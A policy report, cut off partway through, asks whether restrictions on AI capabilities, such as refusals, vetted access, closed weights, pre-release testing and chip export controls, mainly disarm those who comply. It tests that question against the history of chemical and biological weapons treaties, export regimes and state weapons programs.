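# Do restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities mainly disarm those who obey them? The evidence from chemical and biological weapons

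## The claim, who makes it, and the rules it is tested against

A restriction on a dangerous capability is any rule or technical measure meant to keep that capability from some or all people. Examples include treaties that ban a class of weapon, export licenses, and AI models that refuse certain requests. Critics have long objected that people who obey the rules will give the capability up while people who ignore them will keep it, leaving the law-abiding weaker than before. In 2026 this became a leading argument in the American dispute over how freely companies should release powerful AI models.

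Chemical and biological weapons are a good test of the objection because governments have restricted them for decades through treaties, trade rules and criminal law, and much is publicly known about who obeyed, who cheated, and who tried and failed. In this report, a compliant actor is a state, company or person who obeys a restriction even when evasion is possible. Evasion means getting the restricted capability, or a good enough substitute, by another route. A rule-breaker is a state, group or person who seeks the capability despite the restriction. Some rule-breakers are governments, and others are non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, insurgent forces, cults, criminals and lone individuals who act for no government.

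### From gun laws to nerve gas

The objection is best known as a bumper-sticker slogan. Barry Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* traces it to December 1967, when a newspaper column in western New York mentioned stickers that carried it.

The reasoning is two centuries older. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian penal reformer Cesare Beccaria argued that laws against carrying arms disarm only people who were not going to commit the crime, because someone with the nerve to commit murder is unlikely to respect a lesser rule that is easy to break. He added that such laws burden the innocent and may even encourage murder, since attacking an unarmed person takes less courage. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into a notebook, and it now circulates under his name, a misattribution that Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms...(Spurious Quotation)*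 corrects.

The same argument appeared in April 1997, when the US Senate was about to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide. In *Closer To Chemical Warfare*, Feulner (1997), president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, wrote that the treaty would disarm the "good guys", who alone would keep to it conscientiously. He predicted that Syria, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea would build up their stocks and hold an advantage they would be "crazy not to use" in a war. He added that nobody could verify compliance, quoting a former CIA director's admission of low confidence in detecting small violations, and that vetoes in the UN Security Council would protect violators. He also credited the Allies' gas stocks with keeping Nazi Germany from using gas in battle. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical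 Weapons Treaty* (1997) had given much the same warning eight days earlier.

The Clinton White House answered in *CWC Fact #3*, a bulletin that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. It began by comparing the convention to laws against drug smuggling, which nobody abandons just because smugglers will break them. That is a weak reply, because a smuggling law does not require the police to give anything up. The bulletin's other arguments were better. The United States was already destroying most of its chemical weapons under a law that Ronald Reagan had signed, so it would lose little by joining the convention. States that stayed out would lose access to the market in many dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. About 20 countries were then suspected of pursuing chemical weapons, and each would have to choose between accepting short-notice inspections and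 becoming a pariah. On deterrence, the administration held that American conventional forces could punish a gas attack without using gas.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, according to the Stimson Center. Both sides had forecast how states would behave, and there are now almost thirty years of evidence to test those forecasts against.

### The argument over open AI models

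Gun-rights writers have themselves applied the objection to AI. A columnist in Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* criticized proposals to ban superintelligence, AI more capable than any human at every task, and predicted that bans would fail just as controls on gun factories had failed against 3D printing. But the columnist conceded that a ban might work for a while, because advanced AI still needs big data centers that use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

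In July 2026 the dispute over open-weight AI models reached the largest technology companies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters ("weights"), so anyone can run and alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* identifies the trigger as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Trump administration officials were weighing action against Chinese models. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, earlier ideas had included barring Chinese laboratories from American business unless they had a license, and letting US companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches. Officials worried about innovation had stopped both.

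On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The number of signatories grew from 77 to more than 270 by 3 August, and they include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They concede that open weights carry real risks, since nobody can take a released model back and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. These arguments are about cybersecurity, where the people who find a flaw can often fix it. The signatories give no example from biology or chemistry.

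Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case on 10 August in a Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization and removes checks on whoever holds the most capable systems. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when wrong, whereas justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had such a lawyer. Similarly, he argues, a sole owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everyone harden their systems. He expects defenders to come out ahead because police and armed forces will have more computing power, and sometimes better models, than criminals.

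He is more careful about biology and chemistry. He points out that bad actors have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades but that this has rarely caused significant problems, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. He would change his approach if harmful examples appeared. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and he wants governments to limit the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge.

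The case for restrictions depends heavily on why misuse has been rare. If few people want chemical or biological weapons, restrictions may have large downsides and solve only a small problem. If many people have wanted them and controls on materials got in the way, the rarity is evidence that restrictions work. If people lacked the skill to make them, the past is a poor guide to the future, because AI might supply some of that skill. Zuckerberg offers the first explanation, qualified with "perhaps", and the historical record is relevant to all three.

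In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, likens Zuckerberg's position to the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He doubts that a world of 8.3 billion heavily armed players would settle into balance. He also says that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy, and asks why anyone should trust it for other threats. "Exempts" is a little strong, since Zuckerberg still expects faster science to be the long-run answer to biological risk, but for biology he does stop relying on equal access and turns to controls on materials.

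Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and did not sign the July letter, had replied to it on 27 July. His statement is useful because he accepts the objection for one restriction and rejects it for others. A ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, he writes, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." The ban would bind only compliant actors. He nevertheless wants three other measures:

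- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

He also disputes the letter's assumption that wide access favors defenders. He argues that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses take years even when everything goes well. He says this seems at least as likely as the opposite, but he does not claim to have shown it and says testing should settle the question.

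Each side in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells closed models, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Meta plans to release open models again, and Nvidia profits from the chips that run both kinds of model. Zuckerberg and Amodei still agree on some policies. Both support export controls on chips, which Zuckerberg says have slowed foreign laboratories, and both oppose the ban on Chinese open models. Neither thinks restrictions in general only disarm those who obey them.

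### Three different claims

Beccaria, Feulner and Zuckerberg each run together several propositions that can be true or false separately.

1. Restrictions fail to stop rule-breakers. This is a claim about evasion: the people whom the rule is aimed at get the capability anyway. The evidence that bears on it is a count of who tried, who succeeded, and what got in the way of the rest.
2. Restrictions cost compliant actors more than they cost rule-breakers. Here the issue is defender cost, the protection or useful work lost because compliant actors give up a capability. It might be a vaccine project that a laboratory drops, or a software flaw that a security team cannot study.
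3. Restraint by one state invites cheating by another. This is about motive. A government that would otherwise have left a weapon alone builds it because its rivals have disarmed and the advantage is now worth having.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A restriction can stop most attackers and still do more harm than good if it shuts down enough defensive research. It can also stop nobody and do no harm, as when an army agrees to give up a weapon it had already decided to scrap. A treaty could keep a weapon from every terrorist group and still leave one government tempted to cheat.

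The speakers rely on different parts of the claim. Beccaria's paragraph has the first two, and his remark about unarmed victims comes close to the third. Feulner needs all three, because a secret stockpile matters most if the other side has given up a deterrent that worked. The signatories of the July letter mostly argue that restrictions burden defenders. Zuckerberg adds a version of the third part when he warns against restrictions "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths", though he fears a rival that never agreed to any limit, not one that agreed and cheated. Amodei's objection to the ban on Chinese models uses only the first part, that the rule would miss its target. Whether any of the three holds depends on the restriction and on what a rule-breaker has to obtain.

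### The rules on chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, never to help anyone else obtain them, and to take whatever national measures are needed to prevent these activities. The United Nations, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), counted 189 member states in September 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, now lists 190 on its treaty page.

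The treaty has no formal verification, meaning the inspections, declarations and monitoring that would let members check whether others obey. Part of the reason is that the ban depends on what germs and toxins are for. Members may keep them in types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective work, and any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could in principle make a weapon. No international organization runs the treaty. A four-person support unit in a UN office in Geneva organizes meetings and collects members' reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and past programs. These reports are voluntary in practice, and no more than 113 states have filed them in any one year. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask the Security Council to investigate.

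Governments spent much of the 1990s trying to fix this by negotiating a binding protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group took up compliance and verification again in 2023, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress at the August session but a continuing split over transfer controls, with some states wanting easier access to biological materials and others insisting on their right to refuse exports. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for years, acknowledges in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often describe the treaty as weak. He points out that biological weapons nevertheless did not spread as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty a major part of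 the credit. Whether the weapons spread can be checked by counting, but how much the treaty contributed is much harder to establish.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Feulner opposed, took effect on 29 April 1997 and does have verification. Members must declare their chemical weapons and production plants and destroy them under international inspection. They also open their chemical industries to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's permanent body in The Hague. The treaty sorts chemicals into schedules, the first of which covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, reports that eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and that a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Finding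 weapons that a state hides is a separate and harder job than verifying the destruction of those it declares. Chemistry World counted 193 parties in 2023, when Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel were still not parties.

Treaties bind governments, while export controls restrict the purchases that both governments and groups usually have to make to get weapons. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used mustard and nerve agents against Iran. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), Iraq had obtained some of the ingredients through ordinary legal trade. Several exporting countries tightened their rules, found that the rules did not match, and began meeting to align them. These meetings became the Australia Group, which grew from 15 countries in 1985 to 42 countries and the European Union, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia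 Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong. The group is not a treaty, and membership is voluntary. Its members keep common lists of chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and dual-use equipment, and each member licenses exports under its own law. Members are supposed to refuse a sale that raises concern about a weapons program. The group publishes its lists, and many non-member countries use them too.

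Non-state actors don't sign treaties, so UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, places duties on governments instead. Every UN member must refuse to support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, outlaw their efforts, and control the relevant materials at home and at the border. A state that never joined the Biological Weapons Convention therefore still has a duty to stop private groups on its territory from acquiring biological weapons.

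The last layer of rules is national. Many governments keep a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and require laboratories to register before holding them. The United States calls the entries on its list "select agents" and requires people who work with them to pass an FBI security check first. Of all these rules, these lists fall most directly on people who comply, since those who fill in the forms are mostly scientists studying disease.

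### The controls on AI

AI developers and governments use five main kinds of restriction, and a rule-breaker might get around each one at a different point. Judging how well they have worked requires evidence on AI itself.

Most people first encounter AI restrictions as refusals and monitoring. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, adds filters that block dangerous exchanges, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. These measures affect everyone who uses that developer's service, including biologists with legitimate questions, but not people who use a different model.

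Vetted access is meant to reduce that burden on legitimate users. The developer checks who a customer is and what they are working on, then switches on capabilities that stay off for everyone else. A vaccine laboratory or a team that repairs software might qualify. The scheme resembles the registration of pathogen laboratories, and how well it works depends a good deal on how many of the people who deserve access apply and get it.

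Both of these depend on closed weights. While only the developer holds a model's parameters, it can change what the model refuses, cut off an account or withdraw the model. Amodei notes that once the weights are released, guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can recall the weights. Distillation can partly get around even closed weights, because a rival can train its own model on the closed model's answers without seeing its parameters. Anthropic bans accounts it catches doing this on a large scale, but concedes that it often identifies them only after much of the copying has happened.

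In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside body measures what a model can do, including how much it would help with a biological or cyber attack, before the public gets it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order reviving a federal review of this kind, which he had abolished 17 months earlier. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory and says it would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks that is possible because China also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. Zuckerberg worries that American companies could lose their lead after even a month's delay, and would rather give the government early copies of models during training.

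Chip export controls are the closest counterpart to the Australia Group's lists. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The aim is to limit how powerful a model a rival can train, regardless of what the rival has promised. Smugglers do get chips through, and Amodei calls the smuggling "rampant", but he still regards the controls as the most direct measure available because China's own factories make too few chips to close the gap.

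## When a restriction disarms only the people who obey it

Opponents of a restriction often rest their case on evasion, but a restriction that most attackers evade can still do more good than harm. Five quantities decide whether it does:

- *A* is the harm to expect from attackers if there is no restriction.
- *b* is the share of that harm for which the restricted capability is the binding barrier, the obstacle that actually stops an attacker, so that removing it would change the outcome.
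- *e* is the share of those cases in which the attacker evades the restriction.
- *D* is the harm that defenders avert by using the capability.
- *d* is the share of *D* that defenders lose under the restriction.

The restriction prevents *b*(1 − *e*)*A* of harm and gives up *dD* of protection, so it helps if

*b*(1 − *e*)*A* > *dD*

Suppose *A* is 100 and *D* is 200, in any unit of harm. *D* can be larger than *A* because *A* counts only the harm that attackers still manage to do, and because defenders may use the capability against other dangers, such as ordinary disease. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

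| Case | *b* | *e* | *d* | Harm prevented | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half evade, defenders lose little | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30 | 10 |
| Half evade, defenders lose more | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Most evade, defenders lose little | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 12 | 10 |
| Nobody evades, few attackers need the capability | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 |

The top two rows differ only in how much defenders give up, which is enough to turn a good restriction into a bad one. In the third row, four out of five attackers evade the restriction, yet it still does slightly more good than harm. The restriction does net harm once evasion exceeds 83% if *d* is 0.05, or a third if *d* is 0.2.

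Supporters of restrictions tend to overlook the case in the bottom row. Enforcement there is perfect, but attackers rarely needed the capability, so the restriction prevents little. A ban on written instructions would be like this if attackers' real obstacle were tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't get from instructions.

Feulner's claim that restraint by one state tempts others to cheat is about *A*. In the first row, 70 units of harm remain after the restriction. If the restriction also encouraged more attacks, so that the remaining harm rose by a tenth, it would prevent 23 units instead of 30. The remaining harm would have to rise by about 29% to cancel the whole net benefit, so the temptation would have to be fairly strong.

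The inequality is only a rough guide because *A* and *D* are separate numbers in it but interact in practice. Defenders who lose a tool may fail to stop attackers who evaded the rule, which makes evasion more damaging. Taking a capability away from defenders can also reduce the damage, if attackers would have stolen it from them.

Averages are also misleading when most of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes. Suppose small attacks cause 10 units of harm a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that causes 9,000. The average is 100 units a year, but 90 of those come from an event that has a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years. A restriction could fail against nine out of ten small attackers and still be very valuable if it halved the chance of the large attack. A count of past attacks would show little of this benefit.

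Attackers also differ in *b* and *e*. In August 2026 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a report on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the analysts sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with science nearly as advanced as America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual but mostly won't stop a state, which other governments have to deter instead. Ideologically driven groups are often fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The same restriction can therefore pass the test for lone attackers and do almost nothing about governments. The balance may also shift over time, because AI widens the range of people who might be able to make a biological weapon, according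 to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which covers the same report. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### Restraint between rival states

Governments watch and respond to one another, so for them *A* is not a fixed number. Suppose two rivals could each build a weapon. Both would rather that neither had it than that both did, because weapons are expensive and dangerous. But the best outcome for each is to be the only one with the weapon, and the worst is to be the only one without it. If they choose only once, each does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

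Real states deal with each other year after year, which makes restraint possible. A state that cheats today can lose the benefits of the agreement tomorrow. Restraint lasts if the other side notices the cheating soon enough and the punishment outweighs what the cheater gained.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give an example in which two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement, and each values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings a punishment that lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of ending the agreement forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should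 carry over to weapons, so that the more states want a weapon, the stronger the threat needed to make them keep a ban on it.

The skeptics' best argument is that democracies don't carry out their threats to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States plays down violations to protect negotiations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). The history of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s partly supports this. Downs and his coauthors cite historians who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics hindered its response to the ones it knew about. But the same historians found cheating on all sides, so the treaty did not disarm honest states while dishonest ones armed. Italy and Japan each built a cruiser 20% over its announced size, and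 two American aircraft carriers came out at close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

Verification should solve much of the problem. If cheating always comes to light at once, the honest side can respond and loses nothing by having signed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to it. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded yet, the watcher notices it with probability τ. *S* is what the two states together save by having an agreement, *G* is the cheater's gain from being armed rather than punished, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. An agreement can hold if

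δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is what a cheater stands to lose and the right side is what it stands to gain. Suppose, as an invented example, that *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and δ is 0.95. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher needs to catch about a third of attempts that are still under way. If the chance is 20%, the watcher needs to catch 87%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require far better monitoring. Dual-use capabilities are also harder to monitor, because an inspector has trouble telling a violation from ordinary work. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are easy to see and look like nothing else, with cyber weapons.

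A state can always allow more monitoring, but inspectors also see things such as weak defenses, military secrets and targets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, an agreement is always possible without this trade-off, however tempting it is to cheat, but the trade-off can mean that one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept.

They find the trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could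 count from outside the other's territory. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but three cases cannot show how often the trade-off, rather than plain hostility, prevented an agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to explain with this theory, because nearly every state joined it even though it has no verification system. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, such an agreement holds only if its members have little temptation to cheat or can monitor one another well enough without inspectors. Biology laboratories are hard to monitor from outside, so either most members did not much want the weapons or some could cheat undetected.

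### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

If most members did not much want the weapons, the treaty may deserve little credit for their compliance. Political scientists have argued about this for thirty years. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his coauthors answered with a story about a school board member who wants to cut rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more in her district than in one that rehearses more, and declares rehearsals useless, missing that orchestras with less rehearsal choose easier music.

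States likewise choose treaties that are easy to obey. The 1979 SALT II agreement required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. States made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. High compliance with treaties like these shows little about whether states would comply with one that required a real sacrifice.

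The best-known statistical test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a rule against restricting everyday cross-border payments that members can choose to accept. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, estimated in 2000 that accepting it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF urges countries to sign once they have already dropped their restrictions. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, and in those years they behaved just like countries that had already signed. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore mixes the effect of signing with the differences that led some countries to sign. After correcting for hidden differences between the groups, von Stein put the treaty's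 effect at 13 percentage points and concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Because signing is burdensome, mainly governments that mean to comply will sign, and once they have signed, breaking the treaty would hurt their reputation. They add that dropping restrictions in order to sign is itself an effect of the treaty. They also found that much of the gap between the 27-point and 13-point estimates came from modeling choices other than the correction for selection, above all how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed, the correction lowered the estimate only from about 14 points to 10 in the first year after a restriction and from 16 to 13 in the second.

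Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger argument, since even von Stein's own figure is not small. But this exchange is a weaker guide to weapons, because IMF rules concern finance, where treaties do best. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties outside trade and finance often miss their aims, and that enforcement provisions are the main thing negotiators could change to improve them.

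The closest test involving weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is inconclusive. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that only North Korea has left the treaty and that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That would be true whether the treaty held states back or the states that wanted the bomb stayed out. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies with varied results and raises the question of whether statistics can settle the matter.

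The screening view gives critics of arms control little support. If a treaty attracts only states that did not want the weapon, it prevents very little, but the states that obey it have also given up almost nothing, so the complaint that it disarms them is wrong. The complaint is right only if a treaty holds back some members and leaves others free to cheat. Whether the chemical and biological treaties did this depends on which governments had weapons programs and why they ended them.

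### What defenders need

The size of *d* depends mostly on whether defenders need the same thing as attackers. For chemical and biological weapons, they mostly don't. A gas mask protects a soldier whose army has no nerve gas, and a vaccine works in a country that has never had a germ weapon. Mask and vaccine designers do need small amounts of the agent or the germ, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows for that. Rules on those samples can hinder researchers, but a ban on the weapons themselves leaves defensive work nearly intact.

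Deterrence is the exception. If, as Feulner held, it takes gas to deter gas, a country that gives up its chemical weapons also gives up a defense against them. How much it loses depends on how well something else can deter a gas attack.

Software is different because nobody can fix a flaw before somebody finds it, and finding it takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. An AI model that refuses to look for flaws is as useless to maintainers as to attackers. The essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* notes that defenders have to close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders therefore have more searching to do and lose more when a tool disappears, although people often cite the same asymmetry as a reason to keep hacking tools scarce. The argument in the July letter on open-weight models is strongest for software.

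The essay describes a similar imbalance in biology. It reports that Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded in August 2025 that biology favors the attacker. But giving defenders the weapon would not help much there, because they can't patch people the way they patch software. Making attacks harder gives defenders more time for slow defenses such as vaccines.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center expect AI tools for biology to speed up drug discovery, mRNA design and cell therapies, but warn that the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) similarly write in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI could improve the military's detection and crisis response while enabling more sophisticated threats. The breadth of a restriction therefore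 matters a lot. Medicine loses very little if a model refuses only requests about weapons, but a lot if it refuses most questions about viruses.

With the illustrative numbers, a broad rule has to prevent much more evasion than a narrow one to do as much good. If a narrow rule has *d* at 0.05 and half the attackers evade it, the net gain is 20. A broader rule that raised *d* to 0.2 would have to eliminate evasion just to match that. Vetted access is a way around this, but some attackers may get through the vetting.

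### Comparing AI with weapons control

Most published comparisons set AI beside nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is useful across the whole economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and is developing fast and unpredictably. Experts also disagree far more about its dangers than about those of nuclear weapons. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because failures can teach something. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance and refused. If that reading is right, rivals are unlikely to accept AI rules that freeze the leader's advantage, and a rule that only the leader's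 friends obey would mostly restrict them while leaving its rivals free.

Dasdan, a consultant in California, brought chemical and biological weapons into the comparison in a table first published in December 2025. The ratings in Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, are the author's own judgment:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
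| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, large civilian industry | Mainly military, civilian power sector | Both |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible, enrichment partly visible | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Materials are observable | Difficult, large computing sites partly observable |
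| Reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time to reach a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI is harder to control than any of these weapons on most of the eight dimensions. This is plausible for the case Dasdan has in mind, an agreement to slow the development of AI at or above human level, but it applies much less to narrower rules. A rule that models must not help make nerve agents would not require any country to give up AI's economic value, so the rows on strategic value, overlapping motives and substitutes hardly matter to it.

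Those rows also overlap. The entries on strategic value, overlapping motives and civilian use all reflect AI's large civilian value, so the eight dimensions provide less evidence than they appear to. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the underlying dilemma more simply as states wanting to limit a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

Putting chemical and biological weapons in one column also hides the most interesting comparison, which is between the two. If biological weapons spread less than people feared even without inspectors, as Guthrie holds, AI's poor score on verification may matter less than it seems to. Dasdan would attribute the limited spread to the weapons' low military value and the strong taboo against them, and neither applies to AI. Frontier AI does better than chemical and biological weapons on entry barriers, because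 few organizations can afford to train the strongest models.

Dasdan's rating of verification as "difficult" is fair for now, though the difficulty depends partly on how much governments invest in verification tools. People hope to inspect computing power, or compute, because training a large model takes so much of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that compute can be detected and counted and that governments can deny it to others, and examines which of 20 proposed control mechanisms engineers can build. Cloud companies already record the data needed to spot large training runs. Software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but on systems whose users were not trying to hide it. The tools a treaty would need most, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are the least developed. Ansari cites an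 estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. This approach depends on chipmaking being concentrated in a few companies, which may no longer be the case by then.

Until those tools exist, an AI treaty would depend on weaker incentives to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power used in training, with no technical means of enforcing it. States would then comply mainly to avoid the damage to their reputation from breaking their word, which is a weak incentive if leading in AI also brings prestige. Finke proposes an exit clause with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken, so that members could resume competing before an outsider caught up. This limits what a compliant state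 can lose, provided it can see the outsider building.

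## How many states gave the weapons up, and why

It is harder to find out which governments had chemical or biological weapons programs, and why they stopped, than it is for nuclear weapons. A nuclear test can be detected from far away, but a germ weapons laboratory looks much like any other.

### Two lists of programs

Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries that have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Seven had one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s. They put today's number at a historic low, citing *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), in which, by their summary, the U.S. Department of State lists Russia and North Korea as having offensive programs, judges that Iran still intends to research biological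 agents for offensive purposes, and raises concerns about some of China's activities. Even if all four had programs, that would be fewer than the seven between the wars.

The typical program was also small, with fewer than 100 staff, and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale. The Soviet program, with tens of thousands of employees, was by far the largest.

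The late-1970s peak is awkward for supporters of the Biological Weapons Convention, because it means that programs were most numerous just after the ban took effect in 1975. But another dataset puts the peak earlier. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation, dated the state chemical and biological programs between 1946 and 2010. He started from a list that the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang had published in 2014, traced its allegations back to their original sources as far as he could, and then looked for further evidence. He counted a state as pursuing a weapon once it decided to start an offensive program, and as possessing one once it decided to produce and stockpile it. Possession ended when the state destroyed its stockpile, or declared it and placed it under international supervision for destruction. His totals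 are much lower than those of the earlier list:

| Number of states that | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

Horowitz and Narang did not define pursuit or possession, and they relied heavily on allegations by the US government. They list Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although the main allegation was that it had let Soviet forces keep and use their own chemical weapons there. They list China as still possessing chemical weapons in 2000 because American sources said its industry could produce them quickly. Most of the states that Poor Toulabi removed from their list are developing countries. He also added cases the list had missed, including Canada's research on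 chemical and biological weapons and Israel's biological program.

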